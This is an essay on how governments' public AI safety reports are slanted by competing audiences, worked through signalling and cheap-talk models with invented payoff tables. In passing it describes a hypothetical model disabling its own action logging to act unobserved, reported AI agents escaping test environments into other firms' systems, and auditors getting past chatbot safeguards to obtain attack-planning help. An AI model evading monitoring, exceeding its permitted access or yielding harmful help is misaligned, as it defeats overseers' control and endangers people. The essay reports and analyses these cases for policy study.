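# AI safety reports by governments: how rivals, allies and domestic publics shape what is published

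## What governments publish about AI safety and who reads it

Governments began organised testing of advanced AI systems in late 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an office to do it. These offices and others like them now publish some of what they learn. A state safety report is any result, evaluation, framework or incident notice about AI safety that a government body publishes or endorses. Because anyone can read it, officials in rival states see the same text as allied governments, legislators, voters, and the firms and ministries that buy AI products. Each of these groups is an audience, meaning that it acts on what it reads in a way the reporting government cares about.

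A government may want different readers to draw different conclusions from the same safety finding. In a hypothetical case, a government laboratory tests a new model from a domestic company and finds that in 4 of 100 trials the model switches off the program that logs its actions and finishes the task unobserved. The ministry that oversees the laboratory wants a rival state to conclude that loss of control threatens both countries and that the rival should test its own models as rigorously. It does not want the rival to conclude that the country's AI programme is in trouble, or to learn how to trigger the behaviour. It wants allies to trust the laboratory enough to rely on its results instead of writing separate rules. It also wants voters to believe that somebody competent is watching, and foreign customers to believe that the fault is rare and absent from the version on sale.

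A ministry that publishes a figure such as "4 in 100" needs it to alarm the rival and calm the customer. One paragraph can hardly do both, because each reader also sees any wording slanted towards the other. Reporting bias is the gap between what a sender knows and what it reports, when the sender chooses that gap to influence its readers' beliefs.

### Kinds of report

Governments run far more tests of their own countries' models than they publish, and these tests are the most sensitive kind. In May 2026 CAISI, the American testing centre, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, but it gave no results. It said that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published more detail about its own tests. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI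 Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and obtained usable information for an attack from each in under 12 hours of testing. The public version of GAO's report withholds the prompts and does not link findings to particular platforms. GAO also accepted Anthropic's objection that there were too few trials to establish statistical significance or to compare platforms.

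Governments face fewer obstacles when they test a rival's models. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model, so a foreign government can test them without an agreement with the developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared 22 days after the Chinese company released the model.

National frameworks set out what a government asks of developers and how it will judge their systems. Some are public, but the American framework for testing frontier models (the most capable of their time) is not, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026. An executive order in June had asked companies to give the government access up to 30 days before a release, and the White House finished the framework by early August. Outsiders, including rivals, know that the framework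 exists but cannot see its standards.

Incident notices cover failures that have already happened. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. A country can do a lot of both without making anything public. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* noted that the administration had said very little publicly about it.

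### What the state says and what its companies say

A company's own disclosure counts as a state safety report only if a government body endorses it. Companies and governments also have different motives for publishing. A company wants customers, and it may want lighter rules or slower competitors. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that private firms lead much AI innovation and that their interests can differ from those of the state where they are headquartered.

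Rivals nonetheless often treat a government and its country's private companies as speaking with one voice, with some grounds. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the US commerce secretary. The letter cites the editor of the party's flagship journal, who called AI models an "action tool" for carrying the party's message to readers abroad. Anyone who accepts that account will treat the output of a private Chinese company's chatbot as backed by the state.

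A reader in Beijing can make the same argument about American companies. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, and that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. Companies and the state also produce safety work together. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the American centre. The government chose the subject, and Scale announced the results.

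Treating the American government and companies as one voice is still wrong often enough to matter. The July incidents became public because companies spoke about them while the administration kept mostly quiet, and in the GAO case a government auditor published findings that the companies then disputed in part. A rival that treats all of this as "the American position" misses the disagreements, which may be the most informative part. CSET also says that matching messages from public and private leaders can strengthen a commitment, but that officials may misread those messages if they lack the context to judge the technology.

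### The publishing bodies

A safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models or represents its country on AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it in February 2025 to stress crime and national security. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers of its own. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* calls it the British government's primary office for overseeing frontier AI and contrasts it with an American centre that the administration has sidelined. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

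The American centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards. NIST (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and serve as industry's main point of contact in government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of the service in a speech that people would want to know whether someone had checked a model, and that the government would not regulate it (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and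 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, tracks how widely foreign systems are spreading, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Because the same office tests American products, assesses Chinese ones and lobbies foreign regulators on behalf of American firms, a foreign reader has reason to ask which of these jobs shaped a given document.

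The centre does not have the final say over what it publishes, either. In June 2026 White House officials told it to stop issuing its reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials and adds that internal testing was expected to continue. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Some of the centre's work has still appeared. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, a joint British and American test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out later that month, and NIST lists guidance on AI incidents under the centre's newest name. The Associated Press therefore somewhat overstated the change when it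 wrote by November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Khanna's narrower complaint is probably more accurate. He says the latest evaluations of Chinese models leave out how far those models repeat party positions, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had asked for published findings on that subject.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), formed in February 2025, is more a network than an agency. It joins universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that already worked on AI safety, and it represents China in dealings with foreign safety institutes.

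The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC, which publishes lists of the registered services. Those lists give names and dates but no test results. A national standards committee working under the CAC's guidance issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later.

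### What each audience does with a report

| Audience | What it decides after reading | Message the government usually prefers it to hear |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Whether to speed up or slow down its own programme, exploit a weakness, or negotiate | "Our systems are under control", or "our systems are ahead of yours" |
| Allied state | Whether to rely on the tests, share its own results, or regulate separately | The tests are sound and separate rules are unnecessary |
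| Domestic public and legislature | How to vote; whether to fund, investigate or regulate | The danger is real, and the government has it in hand |
| Industry and foreign buyers | Whose models to buy or build on; whether to submit models for testing | Domestic models are dependable and the rival's are riskier |

Domestic audiences carried unusual weight in American politics in 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Legislators are also readers, and they can commission the next report. The GAO tests happened because Senator Maggie Hassan asked for them, and she plans an early hearing on AI risks in the new Congress.

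Legislators of both parties worry about which AI models buyers will choose. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, 2026) sets out a Republican senator's case that published tests help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. In August, five Democratic senators warned that companies and governments may turn to Chinese models if Washington restricts American ones through an opaque process. Both letters treat safety reports partly as instruments of trade. Some readers do use the reports that way, which gives rivals a reason to discount them.

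The rival's row holds two messages because the message a government prefers depends on its aim. A government that fears its rival will think it reckless and rush ahead wants its systems to look safe, while one that hopes to deter an attack or bargain from strength wants them to look powerful. The hypothetical model that disables its own monitoring shows both a safety failure and considerable skill, and officials could stress either.

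The same thing happens with tests of a rival's products. Officials who want buyers to stay away will stress weak security, while officials who want money from the legislature will stress how close behind the rival is. CAISI's summary of GLM-5.2 could support either emphasis. It rates the model about level with an American one released six months earlier and calls its performance on safeguards and security mixed. A rival could correct for a bias that always ran in the same direction, but when the direction depends on which audience mattered most at the time, the rival first has to work out which audience that was.

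### Four ways a statement can inform

Whether a rival should believe a government's report depends on what the government would have lost by saying something else and on whether anyone can check the report. Economists and political scientists use four terms for this.

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check when it is made. Suppose a ministry announces that the fault in its model is "fully under control" and gives no data. A ministry with no control could say the same thing just as easily, so the statement alone gives a wary rival little evidence that the fault is under control.

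A verifiable disclosure is a statement that the sender can withhold but cannot fake, because readers can check it. For example, a laboratory might publish its test scripts along with a result on an open-weight model. If the model failed 4 of 100 trials, the laboratory could keep quiet about the failures, but it could not safely report only 1, because a rival could rerun the trials.

Much of what governments publish falls between these two, often for good reasons. GAO held back its prompts because they could have helped an attacker. Scale keeps its chemistry questions from circulating because models learn the answers to widely distributed tests. In both cases, the secrecy also stops foreign readers from repeating the test.

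A costly signal is an act or statement that gives information about its sender because a different type of sender would lose too much by sending it. Suppose the government persuades its company to hold the model back for three months while engineers fix the fault. A government that thought the danger was trivial would probably not give up three months of sales and technical lead, so the delay is evidence that officials believe the danger is serious.

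CSET defines such signals by what the sender would lose by backing down, and sorts them into four mechanisms. Tying hands means making a public commitment, for instance to test models, before an audience that will punish the sender for breaking it. Sunk costs are incurred at the outset, as with a large testing facility. Installment costs are incurred later, as with continued accounting for the chips in data centres. Reducible costs are incurred at the outset but can be recovered over time. CSET's example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret. The scheme fits promises better than findings, because a government that reports a 4 per cent failure rate has promised nothing. A rival instead has to ask whether a government with a different result would have lost as much by publishing the same figure.

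Unraveling is the process by which readers treat silence as bad news, so each sender with better news than the silent average discloses it. Suppose rivals know that every laboratory has measured a failure rate and think any figure from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. They expect a silent laboratory to have a rate of 50 per cent, so laboratories with lower rates publish. Rivals then expect those still silent to average 75 per cent, so laboratories between 50 and 75 per cent publish too. The process repeats until only the very worst laboratories, which have nothing to gain by publishing, remain silent.

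The argument holds only if readers know that a result exists and senders can easily publish it in a form that others can check. American practice in 2026 does not meet the first condition for most models. CAISI published the total number of its evaluations but not a full list of the models, and under the August framework neither the government nor the companies have to release a review or even say that one took place. When Washington publishes nothing about an American model, readers in Beijing cannot tell whether the result was bad, the model was never tested, or the silence follows from the June instruction to stop publishing.

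## The case that several audiences keep a report honest

When a government publishes a result that nobody can repeat, a rival can still ask whether a false result would have served the government better. If the report has only one audience, it often would. A ministry that wants foreign customers will tell them that its country's models are safe whether or not they are, so customers who understand this learn nothing from the claim. The case for public reporting is that other audiences read the same claim, which can change the ministry's incentives. If the ministry also needs its legislature to fund safety work, exaggerating the models' safety to please customers weakens its request for money. If that harm outweighs the benefit of pleasing customers, the ministry has no reason to lie.

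Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, turned this intuition into a small model on which later work builds. In what they call discipline, a second audience makes a sender's public statement credible to the first. The model also produces the opposite, subversion, in which a second audience destroys the credibility the sender would have had with the first in private.

### One sender, two receivers

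In Farrell and Gibbons's analysis, a sender knows which of two states is true. For a safety report, the states can be "the AI model is safe" and "the AI model is unsafe". Two receivers do not know the state, though everyone agrees on the odds beforehand. The sender makes a claim, and each receiver then picks one of two actions, such as buying or not buying. Each receiver wants an action that fits the truth, and neither cares what the other does. The claim is cheap talk, meaning that it affects payoffs only by changing what the receivers do. The analysis leaves out reputation, which might persuade a sender to admit something awkward today so that people believe its next report.

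The sender's payoff is the sum of two parts, one for each receiver. In each state, all that matters for each part is how much the sender gains when the receiver believes the truth instead of mistaking the sender for the other type. Let v₁ be this gain with the first receiver when the model is safe, and v₂ the gain when it is unsafe. Let w₁ and w₂ be the same gains with the second receiver. If a gain is negative, the sender would prefer the receiver to get it wrong.

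Suppose the sender talks to one receiver in private, and the receiver believes whatever the sender says. The sender will tell the truth in both states only if v₁ and v₂ are both at least zero. If either is negative, the sender would lie in that state. The receiver can work this out, so they ignore the message in both states. In public, the sender has to say the same thing to everyone, so they compare totals. A public message is credible if v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

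Economists call the honest outcome a separating equilibrium, because the two types of sender say different things and nobody gains by deviating alone. There is always a pooling equilibrium as well, in which the sender's words carry no information and the receivers ignore them. The inequalities therefore show when honest talk is possible, but not why people would settle on it. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a sender who points out that they would gain from being believed only if the claim were true. A listener who can verify that reasoning has little reason to ignore the claim.

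Five cases follow from the inequalities. In full communication, the sender can talk honestly to each receiver in private and therefore also in public, because two numbers that are at least zero cannot add up to less than zero. If only one receiver would believe a private message, the totals determine whether the public message is credible (one-sided discipline) or not (subversion). If neither receiver would believe a private message, the public one may still be credible (mutual discipline) or may not be (no communication).

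Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a company that always wants credit-rating firms to think it is rich and its trade union to think it is poor. Neither believes what the company tells it privately, but both may believe a public claim. A politician with liberal and conservative constituents is in a similar position. Publicity can have the opposite effect in treaty talks. If negotiators had to make every statement in public, they might posture for the crowd and tell each other nothing of substance.

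### What the sums look like for a government

The numbers below are invented. Each pair shows what a government gains when an audience believes the truth instead of its opposite.

| Audience | Gain if the model is safe | Gain if the model is unsafe | Is the message credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign buyers alone | +3 | −1 | No |
| Legislature alone | −1 | +3 | No |
| Buyers and legislature in public | +2 | +2 | Yes |
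| Rival alone | +2 | −3 | No |
| Ally alone | +1 | +4 | Yes |
| Rival and ally in public | +3 | +1 | Yes |
| Voters alone | +1 | −2 | No |
| Rival, ally and voters in public | +4 | −1 | No |

Suppose foreign buyers purchase models they think are safe, and the legislature funds safety work only if it hears of trouble. Telling the buyers the truth gains the government 3 points when a model is safe and loses it 1 when the model is unsafe. Telling the legislature the truth loses the government 1 point when the model is safe and gains it 3 when the model is unsafe. Each audience therefore has reason to disbelieve what the government tells it privately. A public statement reaches both audiences, so the government comes out 2 points ahead by telling the truth, whether the model is safe or unsafe. A rival that overhears the statement can believe it too, provided the government has little stake in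 how the rival reacts.

The result changes when the rival has a larger stake. In the table, the government gains 2 when the rival learns that a safe model is safe, perhaps because a reassured rival does not rush. It loses 3 when the rival learns of a real fault that it might exploit. A private assurance to the rival is therefore not credible. The government's ally wants to know about faults in software that both countries use, and the government gains 4 from warning it. This outweighs the loss of 3, so a public report that a model is unsafe is credible to both. This is called one-sided discipline, and it is the strongest form of the case where a rival is concerned, because the rival learns something the government would never have told it honestly in private.

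Voters then start to pay attention. The government gains 1 when they learn that a safe model is safe and loses 2 when they learn that an unsafe one is unsafe. With all three audiences reading, the government gains 4 by telling the truth about a safe model and loses 1 by telling the truth about an unsafe one. It would therefore announce "safe" in both cases, so nobody can believe the announcement, including the ally who would have believed the same words in a private meeting. Farrell and Gibbons worked with two audiences, but the same calculation works for three if the gains add up. The rival and the voters together are equivalent to one audience with gains of +3 for a safe model and −5 for an unsafe one, and the −5 outweighs the ally's +4.

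Adding readers therefore does not reliably make a report more honest. The effect depends on how much the government cares about each audience when the model is safe and when it is unsafe. If two audiences both make the government want to hide an unsafe model, as the rival and the voters do, their pressures add up. Two audiences can offset each other's temptations only if one rewards a false "safe" report and the other a false "unsafe" one.

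Opposed temptations are not enough to keep a report honest if each reputation is worth the same to the government whether or not it is deserved. Suppose a reputation for safety is always worth 3 with buyers, and a reputation for danger is always worth 1 with the legislature. The pairs become (+3, −3) and (−1, +1), which sum to (+2, −2), and the government always announces "safe". In the table, the buyers are worth 3 to the government when the model is safe but only 1 when they buy it by mistake. That assumption matters, and it would hold if buyers who discover a fault return the product or stop trusting the country's exports. Likewise, the legislature's money has to be worth more to a government with a dangerous model to fix than to one with nothing to repair. If buyers never discover the fault, the argument that several audiences keep a report honest is much weaker.

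### A laboratory test

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the model on 48 Princeton students in four sessions of 12. A computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails" and was free to lie. Each receiver then chose between two actions. Everyone saw the payoff tables. The students first played 18 rounds with one receiver, then 20 rounds with two receivers who saw the same message. The computer changed partners and roles every round, and after each round the players saw how the coin had landed. Students earned between about $25 and $33 for the session.

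Each game with two receivers combined two of the earlier games, so the experimenters could measure the effect of adding a second receiver. In the game of one-sided discipline, the sender earned 25 points if one receiver acted on the truth and 15 if the other acted on a falsehood, so honesty earned more. In the subversion game, the truth earned only 10 points, so lying earned more. The following table gives the percentage of messages that were true. The theory predicts 100 per cent where honest talk is possible and 50 per cent, no better than chance, where it is not.

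| Case | True messages in private, with each receiver | True messages in public | Prediction in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97 and 96 | 100 | 100 |
| One-sided discipline | 96 and 72 | 92 | 100 |
| Mutual discipline | 43 and 63 | 94 | 100 |
| Subversion | 97 and 72 | 80 | 50 |
| No communication | 72 and 63 | 56 | 50 |

Mutual discipline produced the most striking change, as students who told the truth about half the time in private told it 94 per cent of the time when both receivers were listening. Subversion was weaker than the theory predicts, since four in five messages were still true even when lying was profitable. Earlier experiments with a single receiver had also found that people lie less than would profit them. In all ten comparisons between a private game and its public version, senders changed or kept their behaviour as the theory predicts.

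The receivers did less well, and their errors matter more for a rival. In the game of one-sided discipline, the receiver whose interests clashed with the sender's was in the same position as the rival in the invented example. That receiver acted on the public message only 17 per cent of the time, although it was true 92 per cent of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these players looked at their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other listener. That can only partly explain the result, since players who faced the same conflict in private acted on the message 56 per cent of the time. The presence of a listener with good reason to trust the sender apparently made them more suspicious. Receivers also trusted messages too little in the subversion game, where the one with interests close to the sender's acted on the message 22 per cent of the time although most messages were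 true.

In the games with two receivers, players made fewer errors as the 20 rounds went on. Errors fell fastest in the games where a player's private relationship with the sender was a misleading guide to the public one. The experimenters' regressions estimate that in those games the error rate of the receiver who did worst started roughly 60 percentage points higher than in other games, and that the gap closed by nearly 2 points a round. They found no significant learning in the games with one receiver, where players made few mistakes to begin with.

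The students in this experiment could see the sender's payoffs on a screen, and they learned after every message whether it was true. A rival country's intelligence service has to guess the reporting government's payoffs, and it may wait years to learn whether a safety report was accurate, if it ever does. The experiment supports the claim that an extra audience changes what senders say, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a hostile reader will notice a false report.

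### Why fear of a competitor can support good news

Even an unfriendly audience can keep a report honest. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a company that reports to investors while a potential competitor listens, and Gigler (1994) built a full model of that situation in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*. The model shows that the risk of drawing competitors into the market can make an announcement of strong demand believable. Earlier work had treated that risk as a reason for companies to keep quiet.

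Raghunandan's (2015) lecture slides, *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, explain the model. A company knows how strong demand for its product is. It must raise a fixed sum by selling shares, and it then competes with another company over how much to produce. It wants investors to think demand is strong, so that they accept a smaller share of the company for their money, but it wants its competitor to think demand is weak, so that the competitor produces less. Neither investors nor the competitor would believe a private message. If the company exaggerates demand publicly, it gives up fewer shares but faces more competition. Understating demand has the opposite effects.

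An invented example with two possible levels of demand, 90 and 60, shows how the pressures can balance. Suppose the company needs to raise 180. Under the formulas in Raghunandan's slides, investors who believe demand is 90 ask for 20 per cent of the company, and those who believe it is 60 ask for 45 per cent. The competitor produces 30 units if it believes demand is 90 and 20 units if it believes demand is 60. The existing owners end up with the following amounts.

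| True demand | Owners' payoff after announcing 90 | Owners' payoff after announcing 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 720 | 674 |
| 60 | 180 | 220 |

In both rows, the company does better by announcing the truth. If it needed only 36, the competitor would matter more than the investors, and a company facing demand of 90 would announce 60. If it needed 300, the investors would matter more, and a company facing demand of 60 would announce 90. Gigler's general result is that public announcements can be informative only when the sum the company needs is neither too small nor too large.

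In the full model, demand can take any value in a range, and this limits how exact an honest announcement can be. If investors and competitors believed precise figures, the company would always do better by shading its figure a little, so only broad statements such as "demand is in the upper range" are credible. Farrell and Gibbons reach a related conclusion about their own model, in which a public message about three or more states may reveal one of them without distinguishing the others. Similarly, if a government reports that its model misbehaves in 4 of 100 trials, a rival unable to repeat the test could at most believe that the model rarely misbehaves. To believe the exact figure, the rival would need some support for it beyond the discipline that several audiences impose.

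A rival state can take the competitor's place in this model. Suppose a government wants foreign buyers to think its AI models are powerful and dependable, but fears that its rival will speed up its own programme if it hears this. Boasting then risks a race, so a rival that knows the government fears one has some reason to believe its claims. This argument weakens as the fear grows. *Disclosure-Disciplining Mechanisms* (Evans and Sridharan, 2002) found that opposed pressures from investors and competitors can produce truthful reports when they balance, but that very strong pressure from competitors can lead a company to understate its condition. A government that thinks mainly about its rival may likewise understate its progress, and its modest reports would then deserve no more trust than boasts.

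### When an ally acts on what it hears

In the models so far, the sender cares what each audience believes because those beliefs affect how the audience will treat the sender. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2015) instead examines how an ally's response to a statement can endanger the state that made it. A third state says that it will defend a small state in a dispute with a stronger adversary. If only the adversary heard this, it would have no reason to believe it, since a state with no intention of fighting would say the same thing just as easily. But the small state also hears the promise, which may embolden it to make demands that lead to a war it will have to fight alone if the promise was false.

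Trager gives a numerical example. The whole stake is worth 1, and the small state already holds 0.7 of it. The small state has a 75 per cent chance of winning a war with help, and suppose it has a 10 per cent chance alone. The third state wants the same outcome as the small state, and if it is the willing type, fighting reduces its payoff by 0.2. Once emboldened, the small state demands the whole stake, and its adversary fights if resolute and gives in if not.

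If the adversary is equally likely to be resolute or not, a third state that is bluffing can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, which is less than the 0.7 it gets by staying quiet. A third state that would really fight can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.2) = 0.775, which is more than 0.7. Only the sincere state speaks, so the adversary can believe it. If the adversary is only 20 per cent likely to be resolute, a bluffing state can expect 0.82, so states that would not fight would also speak. At 80 per cent, even a sincere state can expect only 0.64 from speaking, so it stays quiet.

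Trager concludes from the model that the mechanism works under two general conditions. Support must make a disastrous conflict more likely by emboldening the ally, and the two friendly states must want nearly the same things, so that neither would willingly send the other to fight alone. A very powerful third state fails the first condition. Its adversary gives way whenever it promises support, so it could promise falsely without risk, and even its true promises convey no information. The mechanism also works when promises are made in private, because the adversary can watch how boldly the small state behaves.

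The historical evidence comes mainly from British diplomacy in 1938 and 1939. British officials warned that a pact might make Poland less willing to compromise and so bring on a war before British forces were ready. In August 1939 Hitler argued that Britain could not be fully behind Poland, because a Poland with real British support would have been more "cocky". His reasoning fit the model, but his conclusion was wrong, since Britain declared war in early September. Trager attributes the mistake to Britain having committed itself to Poland's independence but not clearly to all of its territory. The case shows that leaders look to an ally's conduct for evidence about its protector, but it is poor evidence that they interpret that conduct accurately. Trager also notes that nobody had yet tested the model's central predictions statistically.

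A rival could learn from a safety report in the same way if an ally takes a risk because of it. Suppose a government reports that a model is safe enough to run on military networks it shares with an ally, and the ally installs the model. If the report is false, both countries now depend on a faulty system, so a rival that sees the installation go ahead has reason to think the government believed its own report. If allied officials only read the report and praise its science, the rival learns nothing this way.

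### Several signals at once

AI policy rarely consists of one statement to a fixed set of readers. CSET calls sending more than one signal multivalent signaling, and notes that the effects can be complementary or contradictory. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* counts both actions and messages as signals that governments and companies can combine. If a government reports a serious fault in a model and the developer delays the model's release, a rival has two consistent pieces of evidence.

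The opposed temptations in Farrell and Gibbons's model can discipline a government because it has to tell buyers and legislators the same thing. A government that sends contradictory signals, such as a reassuring summary for customers and a frightening budget request for the legislature, escapes that discipline, and a rival that reads both documents can see that at least one is slanted.

American statements about "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights, civil liberties and privacy, can please some audiences and offend others. According to CSET, they convey real commitment but may cause a breach with partners who do not share those principles and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. These risks may make the statements more credible, because a government indifferent to the principles would have less reason to risk a quarrel over them. But the United States did not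 necessarily take these risks on purpose, and CSET warns that some signals harm the sender by accident. A rival that mistakes an unplanned quarrel for a deliberate sacrifice will read too much into it. CSET's points rest on a literature review and three case studies, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

### Where the case depends on its assumptions

Several audiences can keep a report honest only if whoever decides what it says faces the consequences with all of them. An office that answers only for exports would count the payoffs of +3 and −1 from buyers, while the legislature's −1 and +3 would fall on another department. It would report every model as safe, even though the government as a whole would do better with the truth. At the American centre, the duty to defend American companies abroad may tilt the staff towards industry, while the White House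 officials who can overrule them answer to more audiences and may worry most about voters. A rival therefore has to know who approved the report before it can apply this reasoning.

The readers also have to know roughly what the government stands to gain and lose. In the invented example, the ally makes a public report credible to the rival because the government gains 4 by warning the ally of a fault. If that gain were 2, the sum for an unsafe model would be −1 and the same report would be worthless. Open politics helps a rival estimate some of these stakes, since American senators publish letters explaining which buyers they fear losing and which tests they want. Other stakes remain unclear. The midterm exit poll suggests that American voters care about AI, but it does not settle whether they would punish or reward an honest admission of danger. Much of the opposing case starts from this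 uncertainty about a government's priorities.

Farrell and Gibbons also assume that the audiences do not respond to one another. But a legislature that votes emergency money for safety work may alarm the buyers, and an ally may restrict a product because the rival has learned how to exploit it. A government that expects such reactions cannot calculate its total gain by adding up the gains from each audience. That method is most useful soon after publication, before the audiences have had time to see how the others respond.

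The most serious difficulty is that a government may prefer to publish nothing. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with a manager and two candidates for one promotion. If the manager reveals who will get it, the loser leaves. If the manager stays vague, both may stay and hope. Similarly, suppose that without any report the buyers keep buying and the legislature, out of caution, keeps funding safety work. When the model is safe, the government keeps its 3 from the buyers and avoids losing 1 with the legislature. When the model is unsafe, it keeps its 3 from the legislature and avoids losing 1 with the buyers. Silence is therefore worth 3 in both states, compared with 2 for an honest public report.

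Mutual discipline therefore makes a report believable without making the government want to issue it. Silence is harder to sustain under one-sided discipline. Suppose that without a report the rival assumes the model is safe and the ally assumes it is unsafe. A government with an unsafe model gets 4 from silence and 1 from honesty, so it prefers silence. But a government with a safe model gets 3 from honesty and 2 from silence, so it reports, and the rival can then take silence as an admission that the model is unsafe. Farrell and Gibbons prove that, in general, a sender under one-sided discipline cannot prefer silence in both states. Like unraveling, this inference fails where the rival cannot tell whether a publishable result exists.

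## The case that several audiences distort a report

A rival can correct for the slant in a safety report only if it knows how large the slant is. Suppose a ministry always understates its models' failure rate by 3 percentage points. A rival that knows this can work out that a published rate of 1 per cent means 4 per cent. Now suppose the ministry understates the rate by anything from 1 to 6 points, depending on how much it is worried about voters, allies or export customers at the time. The true rate could then be anywhere from 2 to 7 per cent. If each new audience makes the slant harder to estimate, publicity makes a report less reliable rather than more reliable.

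### A slant that readers expect

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender that wants to look better than it is and faces a penalty that grows with the size of its lie. Almost every sender exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and discounts every claim, so she is not systematically wrong. Telling the truth would not help the sender, because the receiver would discount an honest claim too. A ministry in this position therefore incurs the penalty for exaggerating without gaining anything from it.

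Discounting exaggerated claims doesn't work at the top of a scale. The best senders in Kartik's model cannot claim more than the maximum, and senders slightly below them exaggerate until they make the same claims. Some of this bunching remains however strong the deterrent to lying. If a safety institute's best available rating is "low risk", even a rival that fully understands the institute's motives may be unable to tell a good AI model from an excellent one.

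### A slant of unknown size

Two accounting scholars, Fischer and Verrecchia, published the standard model of a slant that readers cannot fully remove in 2000. Their sender is a manager who reports a company's earnings to the stock market, and Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out the derivation. For a safety report, let θ be how safe an AI model really is and r the safety level that the government reports. Readers' best estimate after seeing the report is E[θ|r]. The government chooses r to maximise

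x·E[θ|r] − c(r − θ)²/2.

Here x is how strongly the government wants to look safe, and c sets the penalty for misreporting. The government knows x, but readers know only its average and its variance, σx². They also know that θ has variance σθ² across models.

Suppose readers raise their estimate by β for every extra unit of reported safety. One more unit of slant then gains the government xβ but brings a penalty of c times the slant already in the report. The government adds slant until the two are equal, at a slant of xβ/c, so it reports r = θ + xβ/c.

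Readers can work this out too. They subtract the average slant, which leaves a mixture of real differences in safety, with variance σθ², and differences in motive, with variance β²σx²/c². When both quantities follow a normal distribution, the best estimate gives the report a weight equal to the truth's share of the total variance:

β = σθ²/(σθ² + β²σx²/c²).

Only one value of β satisfies this equation, and it equals the share of readers' original uncertainty that the report removes. If σθ² and c are both 1 and readers know x exactly, β is 1 and the report removes all their uncertainty, however much the government wants to look safe. With the same σθ² and c, β falls to about 0.59 if σx² is 2. If σx² is 10, β is about 0.39, so more than 60% of the uncertainty remains.

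Suppose σx² is 2 and x, a government's wish to look safe, averages 2. One government has a model with a true safety of 1 and an average wish to look safe, so it adds 1.18 and reports 2.18. Another has a model with a true safety of 0 but an unusually strong wish to look safe, with x at 3.7, so it also reports 2.18. Readers can't tell the two reports apart. They subtract the average slant of 1.18 from each and multiply the remainder by 0.59, which gives both models an estimate of 0.59, too low for the first and too high for the second.

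The average slant is a poor guide to how reliable a report is. With x at 2 on average, the slant averages 2 when readers know the motive, 1.18 when their uncertainty about it (σx²) is 2, and 0.79 when σx² is 10. The slant shrinks because readers who trust a report less react to it less, so the government gains less by exaggerating. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) makes the same point about companies, where share prices respond more to a report when investors understand the manager's incentives better, and the manager biases it more. So even if a rival finds that a government's reports are roughly right on average, any one of them may still be unreliable.

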